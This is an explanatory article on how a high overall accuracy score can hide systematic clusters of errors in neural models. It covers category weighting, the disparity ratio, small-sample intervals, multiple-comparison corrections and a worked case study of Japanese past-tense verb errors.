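# How high overall accuracy can hide systematic clusters of errors in neural models

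## What an accuracy score averages over

A neural model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples, the training set. To learn how the model handles inputs it was not trained on, researchers keep back a second collection, the test set, and compare the model's answers with the recorded ones. Each recorded answer is called a gold label, and it is treated as correct even if it is wrong. Overall accuracy is the share of test items on which the model's answer matches the gold label, with every item counting equally.

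The usual teaching example is MNIST, a benchmark (a public test with fixed data and a fixed scoring rule) in which a model identifies the handwritten digit in a small grey image. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) puts the accuracy of current methods at about 99.87%, which leaves thirteen errors on MNIST's 10,000 test images. Anyone can look through thirteen images, but when there are two hundred or two thousand errors, readers usually see only a percentage.

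The simplest scoring rule for text output is exact match, which gives an answer 1 if it equals the gold label character for character and 0 otherwise. For example, if a model that puts English verbs into the past tense is given "go", the gold label is "went", and "goed", "wennt" and a string of random letters all score 0. Exact match is easy to compute and requires no judgment, but it doesn't record how an answer was wrong, so that information is lost even before the scores are averaged.

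Two models trained on the same data can still differ in architecture, which is the design of the network, or in random seed, which is the number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Models that differ only in seed end up with different weights. They often have almost the same overall accuracy, but they don't necessarily make the same errors.

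### The score as a weighted sum

Suppose every test item belongs to exactly one category, a set of inputs that share a stated property: irregular verbs, say, or photographs of dogs. (The technical literature often writes "slice" or "subgroup".) The test set holds n items, category k holds nₖ of them, and the model's accuracy within that category is Aₖ. It therefore gets nₖ × Aₖ items right there. Add this up over the categories, divide by n, and overall accuracy is

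A = Σ wₖ × Aₖ, where wₖ = nₖ / n.

The same identity holds for errors. If eₖ is the error rate of category k, the share of its items that the model gets wrong, then 1 − A = Σ wₖ × eₖ.

The weight wₖ is the category's share of test items. Whoever assembled the test set determined it, deliberately or by accident, and it doesn't depend on the model or on how much the category matters. ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for classifying photographs, has 1,000 classes, and 120 of them are dog breeds. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that the curators included so many breeds to make the test harder, since telling them apart takes attention to fine detail. With roughly 100 evaluation images per class, dogs account for about 12% of the score. A model that improved only on dogs would noticeably raise its score on a measure that many people read as progress in image classification generally.

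In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) describe a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% overall accuracy. Its error rate was 34.5% on women with darker skin and 0.8% on men with lighter skin. The same system would therefore score 65.5% on a test set of only darker-skinned women and 99.2% on one of only lighter-skinned men. Changing the mix of faces in the test set could produce any score in between.

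Giving every task equal weight in an average is still a choice about how much each task should count. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, averages across tasks, so a task on understanding sports counts as much as one on causal reasoning. Burnell and colleagues complain that researchers seldom explain such choices, although the conclusions depend heavily on them.

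### Two models with the same score

Suppose a test set has 10,000 items, 100 of which belong to one rare category. Model A gets all 100 of those wrong and is 99% right on the other 9,900, where it makes 99 errors. It makes 199 errors in all, so its overall accuracy is 98.01%. The rare category is 1% of the items, but its error share (its part of all the model's errors) is just over half, about fifty times its share of the data.

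Model B also makes 199 errors, but they are unrelated to category, so about two are on the rare items and 197 are on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 100 rare items | 100 | 2 |
| Errors among the other 9,900 items | 99 | 197 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.01% | 98.01% |
| Macro-average over the two categories | 49.5% | 98.0% |
| Worst-category accuracy | 0% | 98.0% |

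The macro-average is the mean of the category accuracies, with each category weighted equally regardless of size. Worst-category accuracy is the lowest of these accuracies. Both measures distinguish the two models, but they also have limitations.

The macro-average depends on how the categories are drawn. Splitting the 9,900 common items into nine categories of 1,100, each still 99% right, raises Model A's macro-average from 49.5% to 89.1%. Splitting them into 99 categories of 100 raises it to 98.01%, which matches the overall accuracy because all the categories are now the same size. The model has not changed, but the macro-average now hides its failure just as overall accuracy did. The macro-average is also sensitive to single items in small categories. In the two-category version, one rare item moves it by half a percentage point but moves overall accuracy by only a hundredth of a point.

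Worst-category accuracy still reveals Model A's failure after the finer split, because it remains 0%. But it doesn't account for category size, so a category of two items, both wrong, also gives 0%. It also doesn't show whether the second-worst category is fine or nearly as bad. With many categories, it can reflect chance. Model B's 199 errors average about two per category across 100 categories, but by chance alone the worst category will typically have about six. Model B's worst-category accuracy would then be near 94%, even with nothing particularly wrong in that category.

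Tasks with similar average accuracy can differ in how errors are spread across questions. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two tasks on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other of judging whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table problems varied less across repeated attempts at the same question, and more from one question to another, than results on the logic problems. Errors on the table problems were therefore more concentrated on particular questions. The variance figures don't show whether those hard questions have a property in common.

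### From a high score to harmless errors

People who read "98%" often go on to conclude that the remaining errors are few, minor and scattered. Freiesleben and Zezulka give a form for checking such a step. A measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A, so that M and A jointly imply I, and the work lies in writing the assumptions out. (Their A has nothing to do with accuracy.) Here they would be something like this:

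1. The measurement is sound. The gold labels are right, the model did not train on the test items, and there are enough of them.
2. Future inputs will resemble the test items and arrive in the same proportions.
3. Every error does about the same small amount of harm.
4. The model's error rate is about the same in every category.

Calling the errors "few" relies on the first two premises. Calling them "minor" assumes that their harms are equal and small, and calling them "scattered" assumes that error rates are even across categories. The score cannot support this last assumption, because Model A and Model B have the same score but only Model B has even error rates. The score is a weighted sum over categories, so many different combinations of category error rates can produce it.

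Testing the model, however, cannot establish the premise about harm, because it concerns what people do with the model's output. The premise also depends more than it seems to on errors being spread evenly. A hundred errors spread over a hundred kinds of user would annoy each kind once, but if they all fall on one kind of user, the product does not work for those people.

Overall accuracy, A, limits the error rate more tightly in large categories than in small ones. Since a category cannot contain more errors than the whole test set, a category with share w has an error rate of at most (1 − A)/w. At 98.01% accuracy, the model can be wrong on at most 3.98% of a category that makes up half the test set, and at most 19.9% of one that makes up a tenth. If a category's share is below 1.99%, the model can be wrong on every item in it.

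Even a very high score can hide this kind of failure. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett consider a problem in which two classes occur in a ratio of 999 to 1. A rule that always predicts the common class is 99.9% accurate but misses every case of the rare class, which is the one people want to detect. This is a more extreme version of the problem with Model A. Provost and Fawcett report that imbalances of a hundred to one are common in fraud detection, and that some applications exceed a million to one.

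### The case for the average

Overall accuracy is still the right estimate for answering one reasonable question.

Let ℓ be a loss, a number that scores how bad the answer f(x) is when the gold label is y. Freiesleben and Zezulka define the empirical error as the average loss over the n evaluation items,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and the expected error as R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over the whole population from which the items come. If the loss is 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the empirical error is simply 1 − A. It is a valid estimate of the expected error when the evaluation data are independent of the model, when the items are independent draws from one distribution, and when there are enough of them. Suppose also that every error costs the same amount c. Then the expected loss per future input is c × (1 − A), and the categories have dropped out of the formula.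 Models A and B will each cost about 199c per 10,000 inputs. A buyer who pays extra for Model B gets nothing for the money.

Weighting by frequency is also defensible, because a failure on inputs that nobody sends does no harm. The overall average is more precise than the accuracy for any single category, since it uses more items. At 98% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points for 10,000 items and about 1.4 points for a category of 100.

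Average accuracy can still be useful for ranking models. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's evaluation data in 2019, following the original collection procedure, models did about 11–14% worse on the new images but kept their order. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are poor estimates of error rates in image classification generally but decent evidence about which model is better. Burnell and colleagues, who oppose relying on averages alone, grant that they show performance "at a glance" and make comparison simple. An average may be enough for a laboratory choosing between two training methods.

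### When costs and inputs differ

The argument assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that future inputs match the test set. Without these assumptions, the expected harm per input is Σ vₖ × eₖ × cₖ, where vₖ is category k's share of the inputs in actual use and cₖ is the harm from an error in that category. This equals the overall error rate when vₖ equals wₖ and cₖ is 1 for every category.

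Provost and Fawcett illustrate unequal error costs with mushrooms, where calling a poisonous one edible is far worse than the reverse. They find it hard to imagine a domain where the two kinds of mistake cost the same. That is probably too strong, since a machine that reads postcodes misdirects the letter whether it reads a 3 as an 8 or an 8 as a 3, but equal costs do seem to be the exception. In one of their scenarios, a missed case, such as a fraud, is 25 times as expensive as a false alarm. With that ratio applied to the rare category above, Model A's errors cost 100 × 25 + 99 = 2,599 units and Model B's cost 2 × 25 + 197 = 247, although the two models have the same accuracy score.

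Weather forecasting is a more realistic example of the same problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the standard measures in WeatherBench, the main benchmark for machine-learned forecasts, often penalise errors on storms too lightly. Storms are rare, but they are a major reason for issuing weather warnings.

The share of inputs in each category can also change. If the rare category grows from 1% of inputs to 20%, Model A's accuracy falls to 79.2% while Model B's stays at 98%, which nobody could have predicted from the two original scores. The rebuilt ImageNet suggests that even a small shift can matter, since Recht's group was trying to reproduce the original and attributed the drop in accuracy to subtle differences in how the images were collected. NIST therefore separates benchmark accuracy, which is measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider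 population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 language models in the study, so a version with more chemistry would have lowered their scores. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so human intuition about which categories will be difficult is not a safe substitute for counting the errors in each one.

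### Reporting more than the average

Even when the conditions for relying on the average hold, a breakdown by category is useful because it shows what to repair. An operator who knows about Model A's rare category can send that 1% of inputs to a person. If the person gets them all right, the errors fall from 199 to 99. Sending 1% of Model B's inputs to a person would remove about two errors.

Burnell and colleagues ask for four things: results broken down by every feature that researchers know or suspect affects performance, benchmarks that systematically vary and label those features, the outcome for each system on each test instance, and enough information about each instance for others to run their own analyses. Publishing the outcome for each instance matters most for categories that the original researchers never thought of. They cite a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading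 AI venues reported their evaluation results in full.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) comes with OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. One analysis examines a bAbI task meant to test basic deduction, with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. The researchers grouped items by which models got them right, and items with the same correct answer tended to fall in the same group. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. The "deduction" score was therefore partly an average of how inclined the models were to name particular animals as frightening.

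The obvious objection is that published test items leak into training data. The paper replies that developers can filter out known items, and that release can still be delayed or access restricted. This is only partly reassuring, because filtering works only if developers choose to do it, and delaying release also delays scrutiny. The paper has a stronger answer to the concern about extra work, since the responses already exist once somebody has run the test and the remaining work is mostly conversion and checking.

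*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) adds detail to the headline number by tracing every score through its benchmark, subcategory and scoring rule. GPT-5's "0.994 on MATH", for example, is its accuracy on the advanced-math part of a subset called MATH-500. In the paper's audit of 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce them, and 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that was open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

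Suppose software testers compare two versions of a model. The new version fixes 60 errors among the 9,900 common items but breaks 50 of the 100 rare ones, all of which used to work. Overall accuracy rises by 0.1 percentage points, even though the model now fails on half the rare items. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) consider scores for a whole test suite too general to help developers and single failures too uninformative. They instead test by slice, and the new version fails if it drops below a threshold, such as the old version's score, on at least one slice.

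Burnell and colleagues note that breaking results down by category requires labour to label each item, space in publications, and expertise to decide which features deserve a category. Small categories also produce patterns that arise by chance, as Model B's unlucky category did. They recommend using large and varied test sets, naming the features before looking at the results, and correcting for the number of comparisons. They say the amount of analysis should depend on the stakes, weighing the effort it takes against the damage a failure could do.

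## When errors form a systematic cluster

Some category always has the highest error rate, even if a model's errors fall completely at random. An error cluster is a category whose error rate is well above the model's overall rate by more than chance explains. A category has to meet three conditions:

1. A property of the input determines membership, and anyone can check that property without seeing the model's answer.
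2. The category's error rate exceeds the overall error rate by a margin large enough to matter, which the analyst picks beforehand.
3. Chance would be unlikely to produce so large an excess, given how many items the category contains and how many categories the analyst examined.

A category can meet the second condition and fail the third, or the reverse. Suppose the overall error rate is 2%. One error in a category of five items is a rate of 20%, ten times the overall rate. But a category of five with an underlying error rate of 2% would have at least one error 9.6% of the time by chance (1 − 0.98⁵). In a category of 100,000 items, a rate of 2.2% would almost never arise by chance, but few people would care about the difference.

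The first condition rules out defining a cluster by a kind of mistake. If a model that forms English past tenses writes "goed" and "runned", adding "-ed" to an irregular verb is a kind of mistake, while irregular verbs are a category of inputs. Irregular verbs have an error rate because the model gets some of them right. Every instance of the mistake is wrong, so the analyst can only calculate its share of the errors. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) asked the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to find renewal codes in documents full of linked tables. Some questions required three lookups in a row, and on several of these the model returned a key from an intermediate table. Questions that need three lookups meet the first condition because they are a category of inputs, while returning an intermediate key is a kind of mistake. A common kind of mistake is a good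 clue to which inputs might form a cluster, but the analyst still has to count how many inputs in that category the model got right.

To call a group of errors a systematic cluster, an analyst has to name a property that the failed items share, and new items with that property should also fail at a raised rate. A single hard item isn't enough, because it may be hard for reasons of its own, such as a misprint or a wrong gold label. If a model fails one item in all fifty attempts, that is strong evidence about the item and almost none about others like it. The same requirements apply when errors concentrate on several hard questions, as they did on the table problems in the NIST comparison. A batch of wrong labels can even create a false cluster.

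### The disparity ratio

Zhang (2026), in *Not All Irregularity Is Equal*, measures concentration with the disparity ratio, a category's error share divided by its share of the data. Let category k contain nₖ of the n test items and Eₖ of the E errors. Then

DRₖ = (Eₖ / E) / (nₖ / n) = (Eₖ / nₖ) / (E / n) = eₖ / (1 − A).

The disparity ratio is therefore the category's error rate divided by the overall error rate, and a value of 1 means the two rates are equal. Since the category's error rate eₖ cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1 / (1 − A), where A is overall accuracy. This maximum is 50 for a model with 98% accuracy and 5 for a model with 80%. Model A, which failed on all 100 rare items, has a ratio of 50.25 in that category, the maximum for an overall error rate of 1.99%. The limit that a category's size puts on its error rate also limits the ratio, so a category that makes up half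 the test set can't have a ratio above 2.

These ceilings make the ratio awkward for comparing models. If Model A's errors on common items fell from 99 to 49, its ratio for the rare category would rise from 50 to 67, even though its performance on that category had not changed. A severe cluster can also have a low ratio. In the renewal-code test, the error rate was 65% on the 80 questions with long lookup chains and 7.5% on the other 80. The long-chain questions account for 52 of the 58 errors, but their disparity ratio is only 1.79 because the overall error rate was 36%. Repantis and colleagues instead report the difference between the two rates, 57.5 percentage points, and call it "lift", although in data mining that term usually means a ratio like the one above. Reporting the raw counts avoids most of these problems because readers can then compute either measure.

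The identity also holds only if both shares come from the same test items. Zhang takes the data share from the whole dataset but the error share from test results. This is how one published ratio, 47.9, can exceed the maximum of about 33 that the model's average accuracy allows.

### What a handful of items can establish

Suppose a category has five test items and the model gets four wrong. The observed error rate is 80%, but many true rates could have produced that result. The 95% exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, which contains the rates that remain plausible, runs from about 28% to 99%. Four or more errors would occur 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower end, and four or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper end.

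That range is very wide, but its lower end is still fourteen times an overall error rate of 2%. Five items can be enough to show that a category's error rate is well above the overall rate, but they are far too few to estimate it precisely.

The usual textbook interval is e ± 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n), where e is the observed error rate and n is the number of answers. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this formula for large samples. Here it gives 45% to 115%, which is impossible, and if all five answers were wrong, the interval would have no width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the method on simulated evaluations with known true accuracies. Even with 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Large benchmarks have the same problem when analysts split them into small sub-tasks. FrontierMath, a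 set of about 300 advanced mathematics problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Two right answers out of two are compatible with any true accuracy from 16% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a better approximation for small samples, or a Bayesian interval, because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For four errors in five items, the Wilson interval is 38% to 96%, and a Bayesian interval that starts with all error rates equally likely is 36% to 96%. Testing more items would narrow the interval much more than changing the method.

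For an accuracy p and a margin of error d, the approximate number of items needed for a 95% interval is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

Estimating a category's accuracy to within 5 points, when that accuracy is 90%, takes 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 items from the category. If the category is 1% of the data, an analyst who draws items at random needs a test set of about 13,800 to get that many. Collecting or writing 138 items of the right kind is usually less work. Such a set gives the category's error rate but not its share of real inputs, so the analyst needs another source for that.

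### Testing against chance

Suppose a model makes 20 errors on a test set of 1,000 items, an overall error rate of 2%, and three of those errors fall in a category of ten items. The category's error rate is 30%, so its disparity ratio is 15. The null hypothesis of a binomial test is that each item in the category has a 2% chance of error, independently of the others. If this is true, the probability of a result at least this extreme, meaning three or more errors in the ten items, is about 0.00086. This probability is the p-value.

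The binomial test treats 2% as a rate known in advance, although the analyst estimated it from the same data. A permutation test avoids this. It leaves the 20 errors where they are, shuffles the category label across the 1,000 items, and counts how often at least three errors land in the relabelled group of ten. The shuffling is unnecessary because the hypergeometric distribution gives the exact probability, here about 0.00075. The two tests nearly agree here, but they can differ more when the category is a large part of the test set.

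### Searching many categories

A p-value of 0.00075 looks decisive if the analyst had a reason to suspect that category and tested no other. But if the analyst divided all 1,000 items into 100 categories of ten and picked out the worst, chance alone would produce at least one category with three or more errors about 7% of the time.

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the general formula for the probability that m independent tests at level α produce at least one false positive, which is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. At the usual 5% level, this probability is 64% for 20 tests and over 99% for 100. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 100 categories would need a p-value below 0.0005, and the category above would not meet that threshold.

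The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of reported findings that are false, at a chosen level q. The analyst ranks the L categories from smallest to largest p-value, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most q × r / L, and accepts the first r categories. With q = 0.05 and 100 categories, the category above fails on its own but passes if a second category also has a p-value of 0.001 or less.

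Repantis and colleagues show how much a search can exaggerate differences in error rates. They tested 34 properties of questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark about long documents, using 57 questions for the search and another 58 as a check. For 20 of the properties, questions in the search half that had the property showed an error rate at least ten points higher or lower than the rest. Only one of the 20, a high density of entity phrases, passed an uncorrected permutation test at 5% (p = 0.008), and the Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment raised its p-value to 0.28. Questions with this property had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the search half but only 5 points lower in the other half.

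Checking a finding on fresh items is a useful safeguard, especially after an automatic search through thousands of subgroups. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searches one part of the data and tests what it finds on another. It compares each subgroup with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance, then applies a false-discovery correction that remains valid when subgroups overlap.

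Overlap between patterns also makes one cluster look like several. Five of the six patterns that passed every check in the renewal-code test involved long lookup chains. The model got 65% of the 80 long-chain questions wrong. It made 29 errors on the 40 with indirect wording (72.5%) and 23 on the other 40, a gap that could easily be due to chance. There is good evidence for a long-chain cluster but little for a separate cluster of indirect questions within it.

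These safeguards make real clusters easier to miss. Repantis and colleagues planted a single pattern in simulated test sets of 115 to 160 items by raising the error rate in half the items from 40% to between 45% and 55%. Their procedure confirmed the pattern less than 10% of the time. In the two larger designs, the difference had to reach about 36 percentage points before the procedure found it in 80% of simulations. If an analyst finds no clusters in a test set of this size, moderate ones may well exist.

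### Five seeds are not five samples

Researchers often train a model with five random seeds, test every version on the same items and add up the errors. This can greatly overstate the evidence for a cluster. Suppose a category has five items, the overall error rate is 2%, and one version gets two of the five wrong. The binomial p-value is about 0.004. If the other four versions fail on the same two items, the total is ten errors in 25 answers, and the p-value falls to roughly one in 40 billion. The extra versions show that the two errors recur across seeds, but the researchers have still tested only five items from the category, and a different five might have given no errors.

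The design effect corrects for this. If each item contributes m answers, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how strongly answers to the same item agree. Dividing the number of answers by this factor gives the effective sample size. For five items and five seeds, the 25 answers are worth 25 independent ones if ρ is 0, about 8 if it is 0.5, and only 5 if it is 1. A simple alternative is to average the five results for each item and run the permutation test on the items. Zhang's binomial tests pool errors from five seeds, so their extremely small p-values overstate the evidence to the extent that the seeds share test items and errors.

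The same arithmetic applies to different items with a common source, such as several questions about one passage. Statisticians also call these groups clusters, whether or not they contain many errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought the corresponding correction, clustered standard errors, to language-model evaluation. *evalci* (2026), a software library that computes intervals, tests and corrections from item-level results, cites that paper for the finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as naive ones.

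*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of drawing problems from fewer templates on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the target score only about half the time. The correlation between variants of the same template was around 0.74, so the design effect was 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, and the 100 problems carried about as much information as 13 independent ones. An error cluster of 100 variants of ten problems should likewise count as about 13 independent errors.

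The discount isn't always large. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, Qiu found a typical correlation of only 0.037 between tasks from the same repository. The correlation also varied between AI systems, so analysts have to estimate it for their own case, which they can do from earlier results. Using such an estimate to widen the intervals brought their coverage back to 93–98% for single-attempt accuracy.

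### A case of scattered errors

Sometimes a breakdown by category finds nothing worrying. In *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2026) used GPT-5 to label 99,406 lines containing the verb "consider" from American texts of the 1820s to the 2010s. The model first separated evaluative uses ("they consider him intelligent") from others ("she considered her options"), then sorted the 44,527 evaluative lines into three forms: "consider him intelligent", "consider him to be intelligent" and "consider him as intelligent". The two linguists checked random samples by hand, spread proportionally over about 85 combinations of decade and genre. They found 14 errors in 1,454 lines for the first task and 12 in 1,428 for the second, an accuracy of about 99% on both.

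The researchers wanted to measure how usage had changed, and errors concentrated in one period could have produced a false trend. The 14 errors in the first task fell in ten different decades. If 14 errors were spread at random over 20 decades of equal size, they would fall in about ten on average, so the result is consistent with random scatter. The highest error rate for any genre was 2.08%, for film and television scripts in the second task. The disparity ratio was 2.5, but it reflects one error in 48 lines, and chance would produce at least one error there about a third of the time. The worst combination of decade and genre in that task had an accuracy of 87.5%, which could result from a single error in eight lines.

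Nine of the 12 errors in the second task were lines that the first task had wrongly passed on as evaluative, so none of the three forms could be correct. The error rate in this group is 100% because the group is defined by mistakes from the first task. When Morin and Marttinen Larsson removed these nine lines and corrected the other three, the largest change in the share of any form was 0.11 percentage points, from 17.23% to 17.34% for "as". Their main findings involve far bigger differences, such as a gap of about 25 points between fiction and academic prose in the 1820s. The correction leaves out evaluative lines that the first task had discarded, but there were only three among 640. Even if all three had the same form, that form's share would move by less than half a point.

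The check found too few errors to rule out a very small cluster. A sentence pattern that occurs once in a thousand lines would appear only once or twice in each sample, and the model could fail on it every time. Those failures would matter to someone studying the pattern, but they could hardly change the overall trend.

The study did find one cluster before the main run. In early trials with batches of 200 lines, accuracy dropped after about the hundredth line. Anyone can check a line's position in its batch without seeing the answer. The two linguists dealt with the problem by sending lines to GPT-5 in batches of 100.

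## A full example: Japanese past-tense verbs

Japanese verbs form the past tense with the suffix -ta, and neural models get the form right about 97% of the time. In 2026, Wen Zhang published three papers about the remaining errors. *Mind Your Moras* (May) classifies them. *When Irregularity Helps* (May) describes what happened when Zhang removed groups of verbs and retrained the models. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (September) combines the two studies and revises some of their figures, so its numbers are the current ones.

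Each item in the task pairs a lemma, the dictionary form of a verb, with its past form, the gold label. For example, kaku ("to write") is paired with kaita. Zhang used 3,958 verbs and converted them all to hiragana, a script in which each character stands for about one mora, or beat of speech. Japanese verb stems are normally written partly in kanji, characters of Chinese origin, and one kanji can have several readings. Kanji can also be missing from a model's training data. *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2023 Shared Task 0* (Goldman, Batsuren and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which a standard neural model got only 26.3% of Japanese forms right because the test verbs contained many characters that were not in its training data. Neural systems that replaced such characters with placeholders scored about 93% to 95%.

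### The doubled consonant

Some Japanese words contain a doubled consonant, which linguists call gemination. Hiragana marks the doubling with a small っ before the consonant. The doubling adds a beat and can change the meaning. For example, きた (kita) can mean "wore", while きった (kitta) means "cut".

Whether a past form has it depends on the verb's class. As Pellard and Yamada (2017) explain in *Verb morphology and conjugation classes in Dunan (Yonaguni)*, modern standard Japanese has just two regular classes, one with stems ending in a consonant and one with stems ending in a vowel. Japanese grammars call them godan and ichidan verbs. UNC's *Adjective and verb inflection* (2021), a linguistics handout from the University of North Carolina, gives the endings. The dictionary form adds -u to a consonant stem and -ru to a vowel stem, while the past form adds -ta to both. A general sound rule then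 turns an r before t into another t:

- taberu ("to eat") is tabe + ru, and its past is tabe + ta = tabeta.
- shaberu ("to chat") is shaber + u, and its past is shaber + ta = shabetta.

The same rule gives katta from karu ("to mow"), so the past of shaberu is regular once the stem is known. Zhang nevertheless puts shaberu in a group of "irregular" verbs, type 4-2, and describes its stem as ending in /e/. Traditional grammar treats it as an ordinary godan verb. By contrast, iku ("to go") is irregular, because its past is itta, while the pattern of kaku would give iita.

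| Zhang's type | Example | Verbs | Share of data | Errors, pointer-generator model | Errors, lemma-split model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (godan) | kaku, kaita | 2,503 | 63.2% | 15 | 13 |
| 2 (ichidan) | taberu, tabeta | 1,298 | 32.8% | 9 | 10 |
| 4-1 (-iru, doubled) | majiru, majitta | 119 | 3.0% | 13 | 6 |
| 4-2 (-eru, doubled) | shaberu, shabetta | 37 | 0.9% | 16 | 22 |
| 4-3 | iku, itta | 1 | 0.03% | 0 | 0 |
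| All | | 3,958 | 100% | 53 | 51 |

Type 3 would contain the two best-known irregular verbs, suru ("to do") and kuru ("to come"), but Zhang left them out. Zhang also left out any lemma with more than one past form, such as kaeru, which in hiragana can mean "to return" (past kaetta) or "to change" (past kaeta).

### The errors by type

Both models are Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, and both read and write one character at a time. Zhang calls them the Pointer-Generator Transformer and the Lemma-Split Transformer. Zhang trained each with five random seeds on 80% of the verbs, kept 10% for development and tested on the remaining 10%, about 396 verbs. Mean accuracy was 97.17% for the pointer-generator model and 96.97% for the lemma-split model.

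Zhang sorted 104 errors by hand, 53 from the first model and 51 from the second. The most common mistake was a missing っ, as in akirekaeta for akirekaetta ("was shocked"), with 33 and 32 cases. An unwanted っ, as in okitta for okita ("got up"), added 7 and 9. Together, these gemination errors account for 75.5% of the first model's errors and 80.4% of the second's. The rest were wrong sounds in the stem (6 and 4), misplaced boundaries between parts of the word (3 and 4), garbled compounds (3 and 1), and a character the model could not produce (1 each).

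The 37 verbs of type 4-2 make up only 0.9% of the data, but they account for 30.2% of the pointer-generator model's errors and 43.1% of the lemma-split model's.

The models can write the っ that doubles a consonant, but they make mistakes about which verbs ending in -eru need it. Many type 1 verbs need っ, including every one that ends in -aru, -oru or -tsu. Five test sets would contain about 1,250 type 1 verbs, so 15 and 13 errors are each an error rate of about 1%.

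The mean accuracies and the error tables don't quite agree. The accuracies imply 56 and 60 errors for the two models over five runs of 396 verbs, three and nine more than the tables show. Type 4-2 verbs' share of the errors would fall to 29% and 37% if none of the missing errors were on those verbs, and rise to 34% and 52% if all of them were, so the errors would still be concentrated in this type.

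### Why the spelling misleads

Taberu and shaberu both end in べる (beru), and hiragana doesn't show that the r belongs to the ending in taberu and to the stem in shaberu. Matching more of the verb's ending doesn't help much either. Of the 37 verbs, 18 end in -kaeru or -gaeru, including yomigaeru ("to come back to life"), whose past is yomigaetta. But kangaeru ("to think") also ends in -gaeru, and its past is kangaeta.

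Another form of the verb would show which pattern it follows, since the negatives are tabenai and shaberanai. Ordinary spelling often gives a hint too: 食べる has two hiragana after the kanji, while 喋る has one. Zhang's models had neither clue, because each verb appeared in only one pair and the input was the lemma in hiragana, with an empty placeholder where such datasets usually list grammatical features. For a verb outside the training set, the models could at best rely on how other verbs with similar endings behave.

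The dictionary JMdict gives an idea of the odds. A count of its common verbs in May 2025 found the following:

| Ending | No doubling (vowel stem) | Doubling (consonant stem) |
|---|---|---|
| -eru after a vowel, as in kaeru | 93 | 12 |
| -keru | 86 | 4 |
| -neru | 14 | 3 |
| -beru | 8 | 2 |
| All verbs in -eru | 485 | 29 |
| -kiru | 7 | 14 |
| -giru | 6 | 9 |
| -jiru | 21 | 3 |
| All verbs in -iru | 70 | 42 |

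Let q be the share of verbs with some ending that double the consonant, and suppose that the spelling gives no further information. A model that doubles with probability g is right with probability

gq + (1 − g)(1 − q) = (1 − q) − g(1 − 2q).

When q is below one half, increasing g lowers accuracy, so the best policy is never to double. For verbs in -eru, q is 29/514, or 5.6%. Doubling at random in 5.6% of cases, to match the true proportion, is right 89.4% of the time. Never doubling is right 94.4% of the time, even though it gets every verb of type 4-2 wrong.

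This also explains why the models do so much better on verbs in -iru, something Zhang's types don't account for. In JMdict, doubling is the majority pattern for -kiru and -giru, but not for any spelling of -eru (the closest is -heru, with one verb of each kind). A model that followed the more common pattern for each ending would fail on at least 28 of the 29 doubling verbs in -eru, but on only 5 to 15 of the 42 in -iru (12% to 36%), depending on how it handled one ending for which ten verbs double and ten do not. Zhang's models made 13 and 6 errors on type 4-1 verbs. Five test sets would contain about 60 such verbs, so the error rates were roughly 22% and 10%.

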